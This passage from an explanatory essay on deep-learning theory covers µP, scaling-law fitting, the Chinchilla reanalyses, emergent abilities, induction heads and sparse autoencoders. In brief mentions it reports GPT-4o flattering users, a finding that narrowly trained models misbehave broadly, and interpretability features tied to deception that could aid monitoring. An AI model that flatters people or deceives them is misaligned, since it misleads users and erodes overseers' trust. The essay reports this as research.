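| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | about one full training run | lower loss than with published settings (1.683 against 1.731) |
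| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | 7% of a full training run | better than the published model on most tests |

When Yang and colleagues copied settings to the translation model and BERT-large without µP, training failed completely. The GPT-3 result is the most impressive, since the large model had 168 times as many parameters as the small one and performed about as well as a published model of 13 billion parameters. It is also the least controlled comparison. They retrained the original model for comparison but mistakenly gave it a different form of attention. They also used higher numerical precision for the µP model to keep its training from failing. Either difference could account for some of the improvement.

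The method has other limits. Settings that prevent a model from memorising its training data, such as dropout and weight decay, don't transfer. The theory covers only changes in width, though experiments suggest that other settings also transfer to deeper models, larger batches and longer training, with exceptions and only if the small model isn't too small.

It is also unclear why the method works so well. Infinite-width theory guarantees that the best learning rate will eventually settle as a network gets wider, but it doesn't explain why this happens early, while performance is still improving. If both settled at the same width, a larger model would be no better than the small one. Yang and colleagues left this as a puzzle. Simon and colleagues have since reported some progress, with evidence that the best settings depend on a few statistics that stabilise quickly as width increases.

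µP came largely from industry. Yang and Hu gave Microsoft addresses, part of the work took place in a Microsoft residency programme, and the team could train models on GPT-3's own data. Few academics could have run the final test, since a model of that size takes months to train on typical university hardware. This counts against a clean split in which academics produce theory and labs apply it. Academics have since developed the idea further. Blake Bordelon of Harvard, one of Simon's co-authors, helped extend it to deeper networks.

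A company that trains large models saves money when it can tune small ones instead, so it has a good reason to employ theorists to work out how. It has less reason to pay for work on the edge of stability, because the use is less obvious. That leaves academics with slow work that suits universities but may matter least to frontier models in the short run.

### Physics and biology

Both results are about how networks train, not what a trained model has learned. Simon and colleagues leave that second question mainly to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology, while learning mechanics is meant to be like physics.

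Some researchers think theory and interpretability can help each other. Interpretability researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, that a few identifiable components perform a given computation, and that only a few features matter for any one input. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, depend on this last assumption. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold and how features form. Interpretability researchers, in turn, find things for theorists to explain, such as induction heads, which are parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. Theorists have since built simple models of how induction heads form.

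So far, interpretability seems to have helped theory more than theory has helped interpretability. Theorists haven't yet agreed on a formal definition of a feature, which Simon and colleagues list among their ten open problems. The exchange also depends partly on labs. Simon and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as closely associated with Anthropic, although academic groups increasingly work on it too. If labs stopped publishing what they find inside large models, university theorists would lose some of the phenomena they most need to explain.

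### Objections to the programme

Some sceptics think the networks theorists can solve are too primitive to teach us anything about large language models. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of a whole language model is a long way off, but reply that theories of its parts can be useful much sooner. µP, a method for setting hyperparameters such as the learning rate, supports their reply, because theorists derived it from infinitely wide networks and it helped to tune a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Scaling laws, which they also mention, are weaker support, because researchers found them by experiment and nobody can yet reliably predict from theory how steep they will be. µP shows that theory can be useful for large models, but the sceptics are still right that knowing how to set a model's learning rate is a long way from understanding the model.

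Another objection is that we mostly care about behaviour, and a theory of parameters and gradients is too low-level to capture it. Simon and colleagues reply that we need to study models at the level of psychology as well as physics and biology, and that interpretability can connect the levels. This accepts most of the objection. They cite a 2026 finding that training language models on narrow tasks can make them misbehave much more broadly. A theorist could know the sharpness at every step of that training and have no idea that this would happen. The same is true of GPT-4o's flattery. The reply will be convincing if interpretability comes to connect training to behaviour, but so far this is mostly a hope.

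Finally, AI systems may work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from human experts working with AI than from AI alone, and that people need a theory they can understand if they are to oversee AI systems. The oversight argument is the strongest, but it only requires people to understand the theory, which they could do even if an AI system discovered it. The prediction about human experts is less certain. Learning mechanics consists largely of mathematics and quick experiments that need little compute and give clear numerical results, which probably makes it easier to automate than most sciences. If AI systems do automate it, theory's low compute requirements will no longer protect academics from the compute divide, because labs will have the best AI theorists first and more compute to run them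 on.

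## When do results from small models hold for large ones?

Researchers can sometimes predict from theory that a result from a small network will hold for a large one. The best example is µP, which lets developers reuse a small model's learning rate on a large one. For most questions, though, researchers have to run an experiment at a size they can afford and then judge how likely the result is to hold for larger models.

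### Controlled experiments

Researchers who train a small model from scratch can choose its data and change one factor at a time. They can also train it several times with different random seeds, which determine the starting parameters and the order of the data. Repeating the training helps them tell an improvement from luck. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter language model three times. Its average scores on 12 standard tests were 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, and they concluded that any gain below about half a point could be luck. Each run took about 16 hours on eight chips, so a few repeats were practical.

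Training a model also lets researchers save checkpoints and see when during training something changed. Fully open families of models offer much of this to people who can't train their own. The Pythia models share a design and a training dataset, so comparing them isolates the effect of size far better than comparing models from different companies. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) covers seven Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is another fully open family. With the training code and a checkpoint, researchers can resume training partway through with one thing changed. But they can't change what the model learned before that point, and the largest Pythia model in the 2025 paper is still far smaller than a frontier model.

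### Scaling laws

The usual way to get from small models to large ones is a scaling law, which in its simplest form is

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α).

L is the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, and N is its number of parameters. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A sets the size of the avoidable loss, and α determines how quickly that loss falls as the model grows. This form assumes enough training data. A fuller version adds a similar term for the amount of data.

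Suppose E is 1.8, A is 250 and α is 0.3 (these values are invented). A model with ten million parameters then has a loss of 3.786, one with 100 million has 2.795 and one with a billion has 2.299. Each tenfold increase in size roughly halves the avoidable loss, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. Going from one billion to 100 billion parameters roughly halves it twice more, giving a predicted loss of 1.925.

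Now suppose a researcher measures the billion-parameter model correctly but thinks α is 0.27. The predicted loss at 100 billion parameters rises only to 1.944, but loss falls so slowly at this scale that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in size. If α really were 0.27, a model would need about 167 billion parameters to reach 1.925.

The researcher would probably notice this mistake, because the curve would be off by 0.26 for the ten-million-parameter model. A mistake in α is much harder to spot when a mistake in E compensates for it, as in the right-hand column.

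| Parameters | Loss if E = 1.8, A = 250, α = 0.30 | Loss if E = 1.7, A = 161, α = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.786 | 3.774 |
| 100 million | 2.795 | 2.814 |
| 1 billion | 2.299 | 2.298 |
| 100 billion | 1.925 | 1.873 |

Up to a billion parameters, the two curves differ by at most 0.02, which measurement error could easily hide. At 100 billion, they differ by about 0.05. If the left-hand curve is right, a model needs around 620 billion parameters to reach the loss that the right-hand curve predicts for 100 billion.

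### Tuning small models

Many researchers have found scaling laws unreliable when fitted to models below about 100 million parameters, and some have concluded that these models are too small. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that the real problem is poor tuning. In their main experiment, they trained more than 3,800 language models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, picking seven hyperparameters at random for each, including the learning rate and batch size. They fitted scaling laws to the models of up to 34 million parameters, used those of 67 million and 134 million to guide their choices, and kept the largest size for a final test.

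The accuracy of the scaling law depended mostly on the number of settings tried at each model size. With the best of four settings, no law was visible, and with the best of 16, the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256, it was accurate. The method of counting a model's parameters, which researchers have argued about a good deal, made little difference. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the error on the final test by 98%, although the law was recognisable without it.

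Small models need so much tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings reached a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At these rates, someone who tries four random settings has a 72% chance of finding none in that range at the smaller size and a 27% chance at the larger one. Poor tuning therefore adds the most error at the small end of the curve, where researchers with little compute get most of their data.

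This is encouraging for academics, because a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU. If researchers increase data in step with model size, the compute needed for a run grows with the square of the size, so one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million. But the project itself was only partly academic, as three of its four authors have posts at Meta. Lourie and colleagues began the work on a New York University cluster and later expanded their searches on Meta's machines, though they say the university's set-up is enough to reproduce the findings.

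The final test was also a modest extrapolation, to a model eight times the size of the largest one they fitted. When they compared independent fits to the same small sizes, the curves agreed near the data and then spread apart, because the estimates of E varied wildly. Errors would grow even if researchers knew E. Suppose that they fit a law to four sizes, each double the last, and that their measurement of the largest model's avoidable loss is off by 1%. According to a formula that Lourie and colleagues derive, the prediction is then off by roughly

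0.25 + 0.3(1.5 + i) per cent,

where i is the number of further doublings. Going from 34 million parameters to 268 million takes three doublings, so the error is 1.6%. Going to 100 billion takes about 11.5, and the error is about 4.2%.

Lourie and colleagues then applied their approach to the old question of where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers at a manageable size. The original transformer had them after each block of computation ("post-norm"), but later designs put them before it ("pre-norm"). The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. Lourie and colleagues compared the two designs at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, using as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. Pre-norm was easier to tune and scaled better over this range.

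However, the forecast for larger models depended on whether the two designs were assumed to share one value of E. If they did, pre-norm stayed ahead, but if each had its own value, post-norm eventually overtook it at sizes beyond those tested. Lourie and colleagues favoured pre-norm because it did better where the laws were most reliable and was easier to tune. This was a sensible judgement, but they already knew the answer the field had reached, so an unsettled question would be a harder test.

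### Loss and ability

We might not be able to predict what a model can do even from a perfect forecast of its loss. Lourie and colleagues assume that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their loss is the same, and their own models fit this assumption on several multiple-choice tests.

Zhao and colleagues found exceptions to the assumption that a model's loss predicts its test scores. They made various changes to a 1.2-billion-parameter model while keeping its training data fixed. One change, sigmoid attention, which alters how the model weighs earlier words, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points, to 32%. A change to the connections between layers raised the loss by 13% but lowered the score by only 6 points. The assumption may still hold for ordinary changes in size and settings, but researchers can't rely on it for every new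 design.

This is partly because loss is an average over all kinds of text, and an ability may affect very little of it. A model could learn arithmetic with hardly any change in its overall loss. Many tasks also require several correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a ten-step task about 11% of the time. At 90% per step, that rises to about 35%, and at 99%, to about 90%. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on the task, though researchers dispute how many reported jumps are of this kind. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

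They also limit their method to changes in the model, because changing the data breaks the link between loss and ability. This excludes a lot of research on understanding models, because researchers often study how training data shapes a model's behaviour.

### Induction heads

Researchers who study mechanisms want to know whether a large model works the same way as a small one. The best-known attempt to find out came from Anthropic, whose researchers had discovered induction heads in two-layer, attention-only transformers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for these heads in larger models and reported the results in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

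An attention layer contains several heads, each of which moves information between positions in the text. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that labels each token with the token before it. The induction head finds a position whose label matches the current token. That position holds the token that came next the last time the current token appeared, and the induction head makes the model more likely to predict it again. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice. A model with induction heads therefore gives "Dursley" a higher probability after the next "Mrs", and when the next word is "Potter", its prediction is worse than it was before the model had induction heads.

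Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. Across 34 transformers, those with more than one layer acquired most of it suddenly, early in training. The difference in loss rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 as training went from 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor this sudden improvement.

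Induction heads and in-context learning might have appeared together for some other reason, so Olsson and colleagues tested a prediction. If induction heads need two layers only because one layer has to label each position with the token before it, then a one-layer model that is given this label should also learn in context. They changed the attention mechanism so that each position automatically carried some information about the previous token. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

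They also switched off individual heads in small models. In those with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. They didn't repeat the test on their full-scale models, and had only 15 checkpoints of each. They therefore rated the evidence that induction heads explain most in-context learning as strong for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large ones.

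Another mechanism could form at the same time as induction heads and contribute to in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* distinguishes induction heads from function-vector heads, which represent the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. The two kinds are correlated, so seeing induction heads alongside in-context learning can't show which kind is responsible. To find out, researchers have to disable each kind separately in a large model, which requires white-box access.

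The small models did reveal something that exists in larger ones, which is a real success. They didn't settle how important it is there.

### New code and larger models

A large model usually differs from a small one in code, data and settings as well as size. Any of these differences could be responsible when an idea from a small experiment fails in a large model, though people often blame size. Raffel (2026), in *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry*, treats failure at a new scale and failure in a new implementation as separate problems. Five years earlier, he had helped document the second problem.

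For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one codebase at Google. They compared each with a standard model of 223 million parameters, keeping the hyperparameters fixed in almost every case. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in that codebase.

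SwiGLU, a replacement for the simple nonlinear step in each layer, lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789 without reducing speed. Mixture-of-experts, which gives a model many alternative sub-networks but uses only some of them for each token, lowered it to 1.785. That model had almost three times as many parameters but did about the same amount of computation. Mixture-of-experts came from the codebase that Narang and colleagues used, so their test was weaker evidence that it would work elsewhere. Raffel says that both methods have held up over time.

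To check for mistakes, Narang and colleagues contacted the inventors of 12 of the methods. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct. To see whether tuning would help, they tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. Tuning lowered its loss partway through training from 2.40 to 2.265, but the standard model had reached 2.182. Lourie and colleagues' results suggest that 25 configurations is a small search, although they also found that models of around this size are much easier to tune than tiny ones.

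Narang and colleagues found that improvements can disappear when someone else writes the code. They used only one size of standard model, so their study can't show that improvements fade as models grow.

Zhao and colleagues at Tencent examined both problems. They put 19 newer modifications into one codebase and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with each, using the same data and settings. Six seemed to help, six did harm and seven made no clear difference. But if none of the 19 had any effect, the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 62% of the time. Only two improvements passed a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests.

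They then trained 12 of the modifications at three billion parameters.

- **Promising at 1.2 billion.** All seven modifications in this group still beat the standard model. Zhao and colleagues ran that model only once at this size, but even the smallest gain was more than four times the standard deviation they had measured at 1.2 billion.
- **Harmful at 1.2 billion.** Both modifications in this group were still harmful.
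- **Unstable at three billion.** Three other modifications made training collapse.

The ranking of the seven promising modifications changed a great deal with model size. The best at 1.2 billion parameters came sixth at three billion, and the best at three billion had ranked seventh at 1.2 billion. The smaller experiment was therefore good for identifying changes that help but poor for predicting which would help most, though with so few runs, much of the change in ranking could be noise.

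In one of the collapses, an improvement clearly failed to transfer to a larger scale. HybridNorm, which uses post-norm in part of each layer, was one of the two improvements that passed the stricter threshold at 1.2 billion parameters. At three billion, training collapsed with all three random seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The code and settings were the same, but the model was wider and had 28 layers instead of 24. Theorists had already shown that post-norm becomes less stable as networks get deeper. Better settings might have prevented the collapse, so the experiment shows only that the improvement failed with the shared settings.

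The results for HyperConnections, a method that adds extra channels between layers, are harder to interpret. Its inventors reported benefits in larger models, but Zhao and colleagues found that it harmed their smaller model and made their larger one collapse. They had tested a simplified version because their codebase couldn't accommodate the full method. Either the size of the models or the simplification could explain the failure.

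### When to trust a small-scale result

A trend across several sizes is much better evidence than a result at one. Anyone who had tested HybridNorm only at 1.2 billion parameters would have recommended it. Lourie and colleagues recommend testing a few widely separated sizes rather than many similar ones. But a trend can't rule out a change beyond the largest size tested, and going from one billion parameters to 100 billion is a long extrapolation.

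Knowing the mechanism behind a result helps because it indicates what the result depends on. If post-norm becomes unstable with depth, developers should worry more about adding layers than about adding parameters. The account of induction heads implies that they need at least two layers in an ordinary transformer, so Lourie and colleagues gave their randomly designed networks at least two. Someone who knows only that a method worked at three model sizes can't tell from that when it will stop working.

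The best evidence is a correct prediction that researchers made before they saw the large model's results. Researchers who already know the results can too easily choose the curve, test or assumption about E that gives the right answer. Lourie and colleagues guarded against this by keeping their largest models for the final test, although a model with 268 million parameters is still very small. A university group could publish a similar prediction about a frontier model, but if it concerned the internals of a closed model, only the lab could check it, and outsiders would learn the answer only if the lab published it.

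## Can outsiders check what the labs report?

When a lab reports a finding about its own closed model, outsiders usually can't repeat the work exactly, but they can check parts of it in four main ways.

| Way of checking | What it can refute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysing data that the lab published | The conclusion the lab drew from the data | Whether the data are right |
| Repeating an experiment at a smaller scale | A claim that covers small models, or an explanation of a result | Whether the result holds at the original scale |
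| Applying the lab's method to an open-weight model | A claim that the method works in general | Whether the lab's finding about its own model is right |
| Testing a closed model through its interface | A claim about how the model behaves | What happens inside it |

### Two labs and one training budget

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little data or a smaller model on more. Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so doubling one means halving the other. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best number of parameters grows in proportion to C^0.73, where C is the compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at 0.50. With a thousand times more compute, the best model would have 155 times as many parameters and 6.5 times as much data by OpenAI's estimate,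 or about 32 times as much of each by DeepMind's.

DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on about 20 tokens of data per parameter. It outperformed larger models that had used similar compute. OpenAI's law had influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, so developers had been spending a lot of compute on models that were too large. Chinchilla's success showed that DeepMind's law was the one to follow, but it didn't explain why the two labs had disagreed. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the cause was the learning-rate schedule, the plan for lowering the learning rate during training.

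### Reanalysing DeepMind's data

DeepMind estimated its law by three methods. In one, it fitted the usual scaling-law formula with an added term for data, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, which implies that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce this fit for Epoch AI. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 training runs from a scatter plot in DeepMind's paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss from the colour. They left out five outliers, but including them didn't change the main conclusions.

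Besiroglu and colleagues got an exponent of 0.51, compared with DeepMind's 0.454. For a model like Chinchilla, their fit implied about 20 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's implied about 70. DeepMind had reported a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

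The DeepMind researchers confirmed that they had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best answer. The paper also made the error worse by rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

The reanalysis refuted one of DeepMind's calculations but strengthened its main conclusion. DeepMind's other two methods had both pointed to about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio it used for Chinchilla, and only the faulty fit had given a different result.

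Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that DeepMind's parameter counts disagreed with the standard formula for all 50 models in its table, by as much as 15.2%. Refitting the scaling law with different counts still gave about 20 tokens per parameter. They then deliberately corrupted the counts to see which errors would change the result. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the recommended ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every count was more harmful, because it changes small models' counts by a much larger proportion than large models' counts. OpenAI had made a similar error in 2020.

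### Repeating the experiments on small models

OpenAI had left word-embedding parameters out of its parameter counts. These make up a tiny part of a large model but most of a very small one, and OpenAI's models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. To work out how much this could matter, Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, approximated a model's total parameters as N + 47,491·N^(1/3), where N excludes embeddings.

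The table is based on the assumption that DeepMind is right and every model should get 20 tokens per parameter, counting all its parameters. It uses this formula to show what a researcher who ignored embeddings would conclude from a tenfold increase in N.

| Parameters without embeddings | Total parameters | Growth in data | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 1 million | 2.3 million to 5.7 million | 2.5 times | 0.72 |
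| 1 million to 10 million | 5.7 million to 20.2 million | 3.5 times | 0.65 |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 1.05 billion to 10.1 billion | 9.6 times | 0.50 |

The true exponent is 0.50 in every row, but among the smallest models it looks like 0.72.

Pearce and Song, who were at Microsoft Research and MIT, checked this in two ways. First, they used DeepMind's formula to simulate training models in OpenAI's size range, without counting the embedding parameters. This gave an exponent of 0.74 with DeepMind's constants and 0.78 with Epoch AI's. They also trained five tiny models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

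Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, went further by experiment, analysing more than 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They began by imitating OpenAI's set-up, then corrected one thing at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent changed as follows.

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
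| Close to OpenAI's | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute used by the final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the batch size and optimiser to each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The warm-up is a period at the start of training in which the learning rate gradually rises. OpenAI's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was more than some small models should ideally have used in an entire run. Those models needed extra data to get through it, so small models appeared to need more data than they did. OpenAI's batches were also so large that the smallest models trained for only a few hundred steps.

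DeepMind's explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final set-up reached 0.50 without lowering the learning rate at all. Pearce and Song also found that the schedule made little difference.

The two papers give somewhat different explanations. OpenAI's raw estimate was 0.88, which it corrected to 0.73 to account for batch size. Pearce and Song set out to explain the 0.73 figure and could do so mostly with the missing parameters. Porian and colleagues started from the raw figure and found that the warm-up mattered too. But both papers, using different methods, identify the uncounted part of the network as a major cause.

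Porian and colleagues' study is about as good as small-scale checking gets. One of their experiments with a constant learning rate took 1.54 × 10^20 operations, which a single A100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do in about two weeks. Training Chinchilla took about 3,800 times as many. Their scaling law still predicted the best model size for Chinchilla's computing budget to within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. The full study needed supercomputer time, but far less than a lab would use to train a frontier model.

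Outsiders could investigate the labs' disagreement partly because it was about small models. Porian and colleagues point out that each of the problems they found fades as models grow, because the final layer becomes negligible, a fixed warm-up becomes relatively short and tuning matters less. OpenAI had drawn the wrong conclusion from small-scale experiments, so outsiders could find the mistake with experiments of the same size. They could not have found an error that appears only in models with more than 100 billion parameters.

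Reanalysis also can't settle a forecast when several scaling curves fit the same data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, reanalyzed four published sets of training runs and found curves that matched the data at least as well as the usual fit but gave very different forecasts for much larger models. Depending on the dataset, the predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this spread arises because the usual fitting procedure doesn't find the best curve. But in an artificial example, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75. An outsider can therefore show that a lab fitted its curve badly without being able to say what the right forecast is. Even Epoch AI's corrected fit was consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10^26 operations or more.

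### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported in 2022 that large language models had "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lacked and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from those models. If they were right, research on small models would give little warning of what the next frontier model could do.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right. As the probability of getting each token right rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and then 0.95, the score rises from 0.11 to 0.35 and then 0.60. The model has improved steadily, halving its error rate per token twice, but its score has risen more than fivefold. Similarly, a test that records only whether a model's skill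 exceeds some threshold will show a jump from fail to pass, even if the skill rises smoothly with the model's size.

The three Stanford researchers didn't need to train a large model to test this. They rescored the GPT-3 family's answers to arithmetic problems, giving partial credit for answers that were nearly right. Quanta Magazine reported that larger models then got more of the digits right in sequence, with no sudden jump. The researchers also reanalysed results from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, and found that most of its scoring rules never produced apparent emergence. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

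Some replies concern how they counted jumps. Their measure of emergence divides the total improvement by the median improvement from one model to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total improvement is 85 points and the median is 10, so the measure is 8.5, too low to count as emergence, though most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet, on which jumps remain under other scoring rules.

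Other researchers looked for jumps using measures that have no threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of partly trained models on two sets of multiple-choice exams. The researchers measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve when the model's loss fell below roughly the same value. Because the turning point also appears in the two measures without a threshold, the scoring rule cannot explain it.

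Chance in training also matters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, and tested them on sums of unfamiliar length. The models' scores fell into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly, even on a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of the answer.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues then looked inside such models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct token stayed close to zero for much of training, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The rise came at different times for different seeds and never came in some of the smallest models. All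 ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned the task, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

A sudden rise in probability isn't conclusive by itself, because probabilities can rise steeply while the scores that a model computes for each token change steadily. Baherwani and colleagues got better evidence by copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the model just after the jump into the model just before it. The earlier model could then do most of what the later one could, so it had been held back by not having learned which parts of the text to attend to. They used small models and mostly single prompts, though they report similar results with larger sets of prompts.

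As of 2026, the two sides are partly describing different things. The chance that a model learns a task can rise gradually with size, as one would expect from the Stanford argument, while each individual model learns it abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, concludes that scoring rules explain some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers still can't tell which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump persists when the scoring rule, the prompt or the subset of examples changes, and then looking for a mechanism behind it.

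Academics could also use their compute to train a small model several times with different random seeds. If an ability appears in one run out of ten, training ten models may give an early sign of it that a single run would miss. This won't work for abilities that no small model acquires, and Porian and colleagues note that most of the abilities people care about don't appear in models of the sizes their team could train.

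### Sparse autoencoders

Claims about a model's internals are harder to check than claims about its scores. Many of the best-known claims about internals depend on the features that sparse autoencoders find. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is designed to separate those things.

1. Researchers run a model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer. Each recording, x, is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers.
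2. They train a second, much simpler network to turn x into a far longer list, f, and then to rebuild x from f.
3. The training minimises |x − x̂|² + λΣfᵢ, where x̂ is the rebuilt version and the entries of f can't be negative. The second term penalises large entries, so most are zero for any one input. Each entry that remains is a candidate feature. (Newer versions enforce this sparsity in other ways.)
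4. People, or another language model, read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and write a label for it. They can test the label by turning the feature up or down in the original model and watching what it does.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic described a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers amplified the feature enough, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. They also found features connected with deception, flattery and dangerous material. They hoped such features might help people monitor models, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from them. The same year, OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4.

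Outsiders couldn't examine either model, so they tried the method on open-weight ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues at the University of Bristol trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. These networks had learned nothing, but their features had interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. This can happen because even a random network passes on some of the structure of its input. A feature that responds to one particular word is easy to label but reveals nothing about what the model has learned. The experiment shows that a good average interpretability score is poor evidence that a trained model's features mean anything, though it doesn't show that they are meaningless.

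In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Anton Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of a sparse autoencoder at random values so that it couldn't learn its features properly. It still did almost as well as a fully trained one on several standard tests.

Researchers have also tested whether sparse autoencoders work better than simpler tools. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared them with linear probes on 113 datasets. A linear probe is a basic classifier trained directly on a model's activations to detect one chosen concept. The sparse autoencoders showed no consistent advantage, even in difficult conditions where they might be expected to help, such as when data was scarce or labels were wrong. Potts, who defends interpretability, co-wrote *AxBench* (2025), which compared ways of steering a model towards a concept.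 Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than using sparse autoencoders.

Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about its own work. It had trained and publicly released a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. In March 2025, its interpretability team published negative results from an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes did better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoders, particularly on kinds of requests absent from the training data. The team said it would make sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

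Labs do sometimes correct themselves in public. This correction did the lab fairly little harm, since it concerned a research method and didn't make any product look unsafe. It is weaker evidence that a lab would publish an equally unwelcome finding about a model it was selling. Insiders and outsiders also overlapped in this case, because Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, was one of Kantamneni's co-authors.

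These tests are strong evidence against the claim that sparse autoencoders are generally the best tool for detecting or controlling something a researcher has already chosen. They are less relevant to discovery, because a linear probe can find only a concept that someone thought to look for, while a sparse autoencoder may find one that nobody expected. None of the tests is directly relevant to the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for which Anthropic's evidence was the effect of amplifying it.

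### Circuit tracing

Features show what a model represents but not the steps it takes from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for finding those steps, called circuit tracing. Researchers replace the parts of the model that are hardest to read with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a part's output from its input. They then draw a graph of which features influenced which others on a single prompt. Finally, they alter some features in the original model to see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

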